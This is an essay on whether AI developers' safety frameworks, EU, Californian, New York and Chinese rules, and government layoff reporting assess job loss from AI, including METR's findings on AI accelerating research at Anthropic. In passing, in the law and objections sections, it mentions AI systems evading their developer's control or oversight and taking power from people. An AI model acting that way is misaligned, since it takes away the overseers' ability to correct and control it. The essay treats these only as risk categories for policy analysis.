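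OpenAI's treatment of persuasion suggests one reason. It dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, partly because many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", which is also true of job loss. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI (2026) has since returned to harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May.

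### What developers can see, secure and sell

Developers have better access to AI research than to any other work. Google says that misuse tests have to allow for attackers who try harder than the testers. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to automate AI research, so it can use its own experience as evidence. Anthropic also calls AI research easier to assess than other fields. An AI company knows how many researchers it employs, what they work on and how fast its models are improving. For a customer such as a phone company, it sees only the requests that the customer's software sends to its model.

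Another difference is that security can reduce the risks of automating AI research. At OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, stronger security is the only listed safeguard. For a model that could replace a whole research team, Google recommends security strong enough to stop even governments from stealing it, and it wants the entire industry to adopt this. The danger comes from the developer's own use of the model or from someone who has stolen it, and a developer can monitor its own use and guard against theft. Under its framework, OpenAI must also halt development at the Critical level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Security does not protect the phone company's representatives, because their employer is a paying customer, and no other safeguard would protect them and still leave the company with a useful product.

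The third explanation is commercial, since these companies sell general automation and a threshold for it could restrict their most profitable products. None of the three frameworks gives this reason, so the evidence is circumstantial. Raman and colleagues, who do not sell AI models, did recommend a threshold for socioeconomic disruption.

Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because developers want automated AI research at least as much as they want customers, and these three companies have still set thresholds for it. A company that could replace its researchers with cheap software would have a large advantage. Self-interest may have more influence on where the companies put the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires it to do some security work, but a threshold for office work would reduce its revenue.

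AI research also gets less outside scrutiny than other tracked risks. According to the essay on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. Outside organizations tested Astra's biological and cyber abilities, but the self-improvement results in its card all come from OpenAI.

### How close is AI to replacing AI researchers?

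In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. It measures who directs the work, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers. The rapid rise is more informative than the level, provided the models rated the work the same way throughout.

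OpenAI tests individual research skills. In one test, a model has to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which was below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In another, a model gets one processor and tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show it could design and run the training of a frontier model. GDPval is a poor guide to employment for the same reason, because doing individual tasks well doesn't show that a model can do a whole job.

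METR uses time horizons to summarize what models can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

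The trend is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that kind could put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

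Models are also much weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of a senior researcher's job, so these results are evidence against the idea that AI could replace a whole research team today.

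The essay on OpenAI's red line suggests that developers halt when an independent body finds that a model has reached a time horizon of two months, or about 350 working hours. That is nearly 13 times the current 27 hours, or 3.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach that horizon in about 13 months, near the end of 2027. An error of the size that ErnestScribbler considers would move the date by about four months in either direction. The proposal is easy to check, but a model could have a very long horizon on checkable tasks and still be bad at choosing research directions.

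### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The best evidence on the pace of research comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

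METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would have raised it the rest of the way to 1.9. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, is well inside METR's range, so the measurement can't show whether the company has crossed it. The policy also uses a somewhat different baseline and requires that progress seem likely to accelerate further.

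Anthropic's own estimates were also close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

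METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

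Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop a release. Anthropic would have to get an outside review of its risk report if the public version were heavily redacted. It promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can also make a strong case for safety.

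AI research at Anthropic should be about the easiest case for a labor-substitution threshold. It involves one occupation at one company, which designed the threshold, holds all the records and let outside experts in for 11 weeks. The experts still could not say with confidence whether AI had doubled the pace of research. A similar assessment of customer service would mean studying thousands of employers, most of which have no reason to open their records to an AI evaluator.

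### Would it give warning for other jobs?

On paper, Anthropic's threshold covers more than AI research. It applies to AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Besides AI, the policy names energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, because current AI is well suited to it and because it could speed up progress in the other fields.

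Anthropic chose these fields for what the researchers produce. A country that suddenly developed much better weapons could threaten its neighbors. Customer service is missing because answering calls faster poses no such threat. But mass job loss could upset the balance of power in a different way, by weakening governments or making people economically unnecessary. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but the company leaves job loss to its research on societal impacts.

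Tracking AI research could still give some warning of a sudden shock to employment. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the ability to automate AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. If AI progress accelerated sharply, developers would probably see it first in their own research, and models that could do most other paid work might follow within months.

Tracking AI research would be much less useful for assessing the risk of job loss that doesn't depend on runaway progress. A model can resolve 3,000 of a phone company's calls a day without being able to replace Anthropic's researchers. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher. By then, employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had been falling for about three years, though AI's part in the decline is uncertain.

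## Do laws and official risk assessments cover job loss?

Developers choose which risks their own frameworks track, but lawmakers could require them to assess job loss. The main laws on advanced AI models in the European Union, California and New York do not mention it. The EU's law is broad enough to include job loss, but it largely lets developers decide whether to assess it. The California and New York laws define serious harm in a way that excludes job loss.

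### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Article 3(65) defines these in three parts:

1. The risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
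3. It can spread widely through the companies that build on the models and use them.

Mass job loss would meet the second part, since 20% unemployment would harm society as a whole on any ordinary reading. It would also meet the third, because thousands of companies build products on the same few models.

The first part is harder to meet, because older and weaker models can replace workers too. Suppose an older model could resolve 2,500 of the phone company's 5,000 daily calls, while a frontier model resolves 3,000. The company would need 50 representatives with the older model and 40 with the frontier model, so only ten of the 60 job losses depend on frontier capabilities. A developer could reasonably argue that the other 50 are a risk of AI in general. That argument would fail for work that only the newest models can do. It would also fail if the developer pointed to a competitor's equally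 good model, because several rival models can all count as "most advanced".

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's definition gives developers little practical guidance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, fills in the details in a chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the Code, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026.

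Appendix 1 of the chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks within the same five broad kinds of harm as in the Act. The appendix gives examples, including major accidents, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, concentration of power and "economic security". It does not mention labor, employment or income.

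Economic security is the closest of these to job loss, but the appendix does not explain what it covers. To a labor economist, it would include whether people can count on an income, but EU policy usually uses the term differently. The Commission's 2023 economic security strategy deals with supply chains, critical infrastructure, technology leakage and economic pressure from other countries. A developer that read the phrase this way could consider economic security without considering jobs. Concentration of power might include the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

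After compiling its list, a signatory decides which risks are systemic. The Code treats the three parts of the Act's definition as essential and adds six features that count toward calling a risk systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, develop quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few actors cause disproportionate harm. Job loss has the first two and could set off other risks by destabilizing governments. It fits the other three less well, because it is slower than a cyberattack, easier to reverse, and results from the decisions of many employers. But a risk does not need all six features, so the Code, unlike OpenAI's criteria, does not exclude a harm for being gradual and reversible.

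Signatories also recognize in the Code that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks, which is particularly relevant to jobs.

### If a developer identified job loss as a systemic risk

Suppose a signatory decided that its next model posed a systemic risk to employment. It would then have to:

1. write scenarios of how the harm could occur;
2. gather outside evidence such as market analyses and forecasts, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
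3. define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimate when they will reach it;
4. decide, with a margin for error, whether the risk is acceptable, and proceed only if it is;
5. report its assessment to the EU's AI Office before release, and monitor the model's effects afterward.

Independent evaluators would normally have to test the model as well.

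The first three steps are feasible. The estimates may be qualitative, and a tier could be, for example, a model that resolves 80% of customer service calls in a randomized trial at less than $1 per call. The fourth step is difficult because no safeguard would protect the jobs, so if the risk were unacceptable, the developer would have to restrict, delay or withdraw the model. This gives developers a strong reason not to identify job loss as a systemic risk, much like the perverse incentive that Anthropic saw in its old policy.

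A developer could choose safeguards that make the Code's requirement for acceptable risk easier to meet. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer that follows the Code, has a tier for models that can automate AI research. One of the safeguards for that tier is to tell governments and the public what the models can do, so that society can prepare. A tier for labor could work the same way. For example, the developer might treat the risk as acceptable once it had given labor ministries six months' notice. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept notice as a sufficient safeguard.

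No signatory is publicly known to have identified labor disruption as a systemic risk. OpenAI's framework for the EU and California covers four other categories. METR's draft lists economic security among the examples to review, but its tiers cover only the four mandatory risks. The AI Office receives the full assessments, but the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so a developer could have considered job loss and rejected it as a systemic risk without the public finding out.

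The AI Office could press the issue without a new law. Signatories must take account of relevant information from the office when they compile their lists, so if it warned them about effects on labor, they would at least have to consider the subject.

### Lost wages under American law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

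- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Lost wages would not count, even though they could easily exceed $1 billion. By the earlier estimate for layoffs in good times, about 10,000 displaced workers would together lose that much. Future wages are not property in the ordinary sense, layoffs at thousands of companies are not a single incident, and answering a phone company's calls is not one of the three kinds of conduct. The deaths that follow job loss would not count either, even if they far exceeded 50, because they would be spread over many employers and years.

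New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, comes slightly closer to covering job loss. It defines "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". Lost pay fits that wording better than California's, and the harm need not come from a single incident. However, laying off customer service representatives would still not qualify, because the harm must come about through either a weapon of the same four kinds or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

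The bill also counts harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through different design, security or safety measures. When a phone company replaces its staff, the first two conditions may well hold, but the third probably does not because there is no workable safeguard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, which also excludes job loss.

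Six companies signed a voluntary joint commitment on frontier AI at the White House on September 29, 2026, promising internal controls and oversight, external audits and board supervision. 王 and 吴 (2026), two researchers at Boston University, point out in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* that the commitment mainly concerns risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats and does not cover employment or the distribution of income. New York's layoff notices include a question about AI, but employers must answer it, and the requirement does not involve testing a model.

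### What the International AI Safety Report found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a separate chapter on labor. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report, which more than 100 experts contributed to and over 30 countries and international organizations supported (Liu and Yuan, 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*).

The experts concluded that general-purpose AI will probably automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. They cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to AI. They report no overall loss of employment, but some decline among early-career workers in exposed occupations. This matches the earlier section on jobs, which draws on the same kinds of study.

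According to the chapter, some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The outcome depends on how quickly AI improves and firms adopt it, and on how institutions respond. The chapter gives reason to treat job loss as a serious possibility, but no basis for saying how capable a model must be before it endangers employment.

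### China's framework

The Chinese government's main guidance on AI risk has become much more explicit about labor. The standards body TC260, which works under China's internet regulator, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, that version referred only briefly and ambiguously to changing views on employment. The second version, from September 2025, described labor as losing value as a factor of production, "resulting in a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

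TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as made-up answers. Application risks come from its use, including by AI agents. Derivative risks are wider effects on the structure of society, the environment, culture and ethics. This last class includes both job loss and the possibility that AI escapes human control. Western developers test for loss of control but not for job loss.

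The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. But regulators can still use it to judge companies, the law professor Wen Yuheng said in an interview with the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the framework's first version, and some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

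Labor may not follow the same path. Sheehan and Singer note that China's binding AI rules have been driven by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, with effects on labor only a secondary concern. The government has since dealt with jobs mainly through employment policy. In October 2026, it issued guidelines on creating jobs, training workers and monitoring employment risks, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026).

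### Monitoring instead of testing before release

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an international group of experts led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) compares risks by urgency and potential consequences to work out which call for tests before release and which call for monitoring. The group did this work for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. If harm could spread quickly, affect many people and be hard to reverse, they recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release. If it could affect many people but builds up slowly, they recommend long-term monitoring by occupation and population group, with the results used to adjust training and support for people changing jobs.

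They place employment among the risks that build up over time and judge the current harm limited. Their main evidence comes from the Bank of Korea. Between June 2022 and June 2026, the number of employed South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs (94%) were in industries with high exposure to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. South Korea also has fewer young people each year, which would lower the total even without AI. That would not explain why the losses were concentrated in exposed industries.

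This approach supports a risk indicator for job loss rather than required testing before release, at least for now. Qiao and colleagues add that a risk can move from one category to another, for example if businesses rely so heavily on AI that there is less time to intervene. They set no numerical thresholds, so a government that followed their advice would have to decide how fast job losses must be to justify testing before release.

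### Why a law can leave out what a report includes

Bengio led the international report, which has a chapter on labor, and chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code, which never mentions labor. The two documents are compatible because a scientific report can end by concluding that experts disagree, while a law has to establish who must act, what they must measure and when they have broken the rules.

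Those questions have fairly clear answers for a model that helps someone build a weapon, but they are much harder to answer for job loss, which depends heavily on customers and employers. In California, for example, the expert report that Newsom commissioned on frontier AI listed labor market disruption among the systemic risks, but the legislature left it out of SB 53 a few months later.

The need for clear legal thresholds does not fully explain why job loss is left out, because a law can require a company to assess a harm without setting a threshold for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections, which are at least as hard to measure as effects on employment. A legislature could require AI developers to report which kinds of paid work their models can do, how reliably and at what cost, without prohibiting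 models from reaching any particular score.

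## What are the objections, and do they hold?

Critics would object even to a law that only required developers to report what paid work their models can do, and they would have stronger objections to a gate. They can argue that job loss would distract safety teams, that other assessments already cover its worst forms, that saving labor is good, that forecasts of job loss have a poor record, and that AI developers are the wrong people to measure it. Most of these arguments weaken the case for a gate much more than the case for a risk indicator, but the poor record of past forecasts comes closest to defeating both.

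### Would it distract from catastrophes?

Safety frameworks cover few risks on purpose. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists only six future capabilities that could deserve advance preparation and commitments to avoid catastrophe. Each domain a developer adds needs its own threat model, tests, threshold and safeguards, which take time away from work on the others.

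A threshold for paid work could also weaken the rest of a framework. If developers had set a threshold at 50% on GDPval, most leading models since late 2025 would probably have crossed it. The developers would have had no workable safeguard to apply, so they would probably have released the models anyway. Staff who get used to ignoring one threshold may take the others less seriously. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that can't be identified from a model's performance alone. They also report disagreement over whether socioeconomic harms can have workable thresholds.

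Some people suspect the dilution is deliberate. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, guesses that people who work on AI bias are trying to broaden any term used for efforts to prevent extinction. A similar worry applies to jobs, though he was not discussing them. If "AI safety" covered unemployment, a government could claim to be making AI safe by paying for retraining. In the same article, Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, by contrast thinks that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

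An indicator would take far less of a safety team's attention than a threshold would. Grading one model on GDPval's public tasks took about as many hours as one person works in a year. The graders were professionals such as accountants and lawyers, not specialists in biological weapons. Developers also already publish work scores to promote their models. The risk of diluting the team's attention is therefore a weak objection to collecting the scores, though it is a good reason not to add a threshold for paid work.

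### The complaint that safety research neglects workers

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, by Hazra and colleagues, argues that AI safety is already too narrow because researchers concentrate on misuse and existential risk, when the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of agency and economic dignity at work. It won an Outstanding Position Paper award in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

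One objection is that AI safety should cover only catastrophes. The first reply uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an AI takeover, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer withstand them. On this view, falling shared prosperity and unequal access to AI could lead to a catastrophe by increasing polarization. The second reply is that people are bad at assessing long-term catastrophic risks, so safety research should not rest on those assessments alone. But this also weakens the first reply, since an accumulative catastrophe is itself a long-term risk.

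Some critics go further and call existential risk a diversion from more imminent problems such as labor disruption, according to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). The essay *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* answers a similar argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu, pointing out that AI's present harms are no evidence that it cannot cause worse ones later. The essay also predicts that AI will cause unemployment or underemployment fairly soon and supports discussing policies such as a basic income, so it is possible to take both dangers seriously.

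Hazra and colleagues make a better case for helping workers than for testing models. They recommend stronger unemployment insurance, retraining, royalties for creators whose work trains AI, watermarks on AI content, and a role for workers in lobbying, but they do not propose a test of labor substitution. They doubt that slowing AI down would work, because development might continue elsewhere. They also want developers to release their models' weights, which would make a gate harder to enforce, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

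Some of their evidence is also ambiguous. They treat a study in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with AI as a warning for the profession, but faster work can increase or reduce employment, depending on demand for software.

### Do other assessments already cover the worst cases?

If only catastrophic job loss belongs in a safety framework, a critic could say that the existing risk domains already cover it. A sudden collapse in employment would probably follow from automated AI research, AI systems that took power from people would be a case of lost control, and a ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would be seizing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* comes close to this position, arguing that total disempowerment is unlikely unless AI is misaligned.

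Tests for loss of control look for models that could evade oversight, so they miss the slow version, in which people could lose their influence while every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Concentration of power gets less attention than the other two, at least in the EU's Code of Practice, which mentions it only as an example of what developers should consider. Whittlestone cites the policy writer Anton Leicht on the lack of good proposals to address job displacement, even though politicians are willing to act.

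A work test would not fill this gap by itself. It could show that AI can do most jobs, but not whether people still control companies and governments. The redundancy objection holds against using a work test as a gate, because tests of AI research should give an earlier warning of the sudden version and no single release decision would prevent the slow one. An indicator could still be useful for the slow version if it combined model scores with economic statistics such as the labor share.

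### Saving labor raises living standards

People become richer mainly by producing more with each hour of work, so a test that treats labor saving as a danger could lead to bans on useful technology. A threshold for labor substitution would have flagged the nineteenth-century machines that transformed American cotton weaving, yet the industry ended up employing more people.

One objection is that markets have adapted to new technology before, and that rules protecting existing jobs can discourage the investment that creates later ones. Hazra and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing economists from Adam Smith to David Autor. They accept that they may therefore overstate the danger of permanent displacement, and they do not directly rebut the objection.

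One reply is that a gain for society can still ruin some of its members, since lower prices fall far short of replacing displaced workers' lost earnings. Koçak and colleagues find this dispute in interviews with Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The two men disagree about whether a few people will get most of the gains and whether displacement will correct itself without government action. They also make different value judgments about whether the transition is worth the loss of stability and whether a change that benefits people on average still justifies policy action.

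Developers could weigh the benefits as well as the harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta's 2025 framework pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments. But they warn that cost–benefit analysis deals poorly with public goods and with harms that are hard to quantify, and loss of political influence is an extreme example of such a harm.

The benefit objection is enough reason to reject a gate, except perhaps where one model is far ahead of its rivals. Holding back a model would deny everyone the savings in order to avoid losses that governments could partly compensate. The objection is not enough reason to reject an indicator, because governments could publish work scores without restricting models, just as they publish unemployment figures without banning layoffs. The indicator should also include lower prices and saved hours, and it should not label a high score as dangerous.

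### What happened to the 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Machine learning researchers at a workshop read short descriptions of 70 occupations and helped label each one as fully automatable or not, and 37 were labeled automatable. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine characteristics of the occupations, such as the originality, persuasion and manual dexterity they require, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They counted occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 as high-risk, and these employed 47% of workers.

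The model reproduced the labels well, which shows only that the labels were consistent, not that they were right. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) doubt that the workshop knew enough about the jobs. The workshop labeled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, for example, although their work includes interviewing staff and designing financial systems. The headline number also depends heavily on the cutoff. About 64% of jobs would have counted as high risk with a cutoff of 0.5, but only 31% with a cutoff of 0.9.

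Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, regulation and public resistance. But they also wrote that the high-probability occupations were likely to be replaced relatively soon, and many readers took their figure as a forecast. *Oops* (2022), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes the figure as the share of jobs that technology would probably eliminate in 20 years, and blames the study for a "techno panic". Other researchers used the probabilities to predict job losses in countries including Australia, Japan and South Africa.

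Three later studies compared predictions of this kind with what happened. Coelli and Borland used American employment data from 2013 to 2018. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* looked at the period after 2012, based on a study of 21 countries up to 2019. The OECD's own estimate of the share of jobs at high risk was much lower, at 14% on average and 10% in the United States. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to 70 American occupations from 2019 to 2024.

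| Study | Employment in high-risk occupations | Employment in lower-risk occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland, 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% |
| OECD, 2012–19 | +6% | +18% |
| Broady and colleagues, 2019–24 | −3% | +8% |

High-risk occupations did worse in all three studies, but they were far from disappearing. The Chicago figures are simple averages, so small occupations count as much as large ones. Employment of fashion and other human models rose by 131%. Without that occupation, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for occupations at moderate risk. Telemarketers had the largest fall, 51%. Frey and Osborne had given both occupations at least a 98% probability of automation.

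Even the modest success in the table may owe little to their method. Economists already knew that technology tends to replace routine work. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether each occupation was routine and whether it was manual or cognitive, Frey and Osborne's probabilities no longer helped explain changes in employment. One of the largest misses was personal care aides, a supposedly high-risk occupation that grew from 1.14 million workers to over 2 million in five years.

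Frey and Osborne were also partly wrong about the order in which AI would affect different jobs. They expected transport, production and office work to be automated first, and creative and scientific work only after a long pause. Generative AI turned out to be good at writing and programming, which are now among the most exposed kinds of work. According to Fortune (2023), Frey and Osborne revisited their paper and asked whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects. Their two-decade window runs until 2033, so close to half of jobs could still become automatable by then, though not for the reasons they gave.

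Today's tests avoid the first weakness of the 2013 study. In GDPval, professionals judge finished work, instead of researchers guessing what machines will be able to do. The second weakness remains, because measuring what machines can do doesn't show how employment will change. Broady and colleagues also grouped occupations by how well their work suited Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4% in the most suitable occupations and fell by about 1% in the least suitable.

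This record is strong evidence against a gate, which would need an accurate forecast for one model before anyone had used it. An indicator can tolerate more errors, but it still has to add to what economists already know, which Frey and Osborne's probabilities failed to do. Researchers could check whether GDPval scores predict hiring better than a simple list of routine or exposed occupations does. GDPval covers only 44 occupations, so the check would detect only a strong relationship. If the scores predicted hiring no better than the list, governments would have little reason to use them as a warning of job loss.

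### Are economists better placed?

The workshop's mistake about accountants supports leaving the subject to labor ministries, central banks and economists. AI evaluators know what models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how a firm will reorganize or how customers will respond to lower prices.

Those are the questions people disagree on. Koçak and colleagues had AI models extract the arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and compare optimists with pessimists. On jobs, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Only 37% of the paired optimist and pessimist conclusions about employment contradicted each other, compared with 82% for existential risk. Someone who expects AI to create new occupations and someone who expects it to eliminate old ones can both be right. More testing of models would not settle how many people move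 from the old occupations to the new ones.

But economists depend on AI researchers for their measures of exposure, and their data arrive late. Broady and colleagues published their paper in July 2026, using employment data that end in 2024 and exposure scores that Microsoft researchers had derived from 2024 Copilot conversations. Neither could reflect the models that firms were buying by July 2026. A central bank also cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

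The expertise objection is a good reason for AI evaluators not to forecast unemployment, and therefore not to base release decisions on such forecasts. It still allows them to measure how much work a model can do and pass the results to economists.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

Developers usually have a financial reason to want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, because high scores can require expensive safeguards. On tests of how well a model does people's jobs, they have a financial reason to want high scores. A company that announces that its model can do an accountant's job is warning accountants but also advertising to their employers, so it may exaggerate both the model's ability and the danger. Executives' warnings about jobs, such as Amodei's, also serve as advertising, although a commercial interest does not make a forecast wrong.

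Experts can exaggerate without being dishonest. Coelli and Borland cite evidence that experts, such as surgeons judging their treatments, tend to believe their own field makes a difference. They suspect the machine learning researchers at the Oxford workshop had a similar bias.

A gate would give developers the opposite incentive, to report low scores. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit the definitions and thresholds in a rule to reduce their regulatory burden. Without falsifying anything, a developer could show customers its model's score on GDPval and show a regulator its much lower score on the Remote Labor Index.

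Requiring developers to use the same test for both audiences would help, because understating a model's ability would then reduce their sales. But it would not stop them from training on public tasks or exaggerating when no gate applied. The incentive problem therefore rules out an indicator based on tests that developers choose and grade themselves, but not one in which an independent body chooses the test, keeps the tasks private and pays the graders.

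## How do governments track AI's effect on jobs?

No government is known to run an indicator in which an independent body tests what models can do and compares the results with hiring. Governments that track AI's effect on jobs mostly ask employers about it. New York, California and Connecticut have added their questions to WARN layoff notices, New York's legislature has passed a bill requiring annual reports, and Congress is considering several more bills. These schemes record what has happened to workers and do not test models. A layoff notice gives at most 60 or 90 days' warning before the layoff.

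### A checkbox in New York

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York's labor department would add a question about AI to the layoff notices employers file. Clark and Foreman report in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* that she wanted data on how technology might affect workers. According to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*, the change took effect that March. An employer filing a notice must now tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then say on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else.

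Employers must file the notice 90 days ahead, but only for large cuts. A mass layoff occurs when at least 250 full-time employees at a site lose their jobs within 30 days, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the site's staff (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). A site with 1,000 employees could therefore dismiss 249 of them in a month without filing a notice, provided it did not shut down a whole unit.

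In the first year, no New York employer named AI in a layoff notice. The National Law Review, a legal news site, suggests that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in the state, or it was and employers did not report it. The first explanation is hard to accept in full, because American employers attributed 54,694 announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, according to the Challenger count. New York has about 6% of the country's jobs, so its proportional share would have been about 3,300. Some of those cuts would have been too small for a notice, or planned for later years, but zero is still a strange result. Employers either exaggerated AI's role in their announcements, left it out of their notices, or did both.

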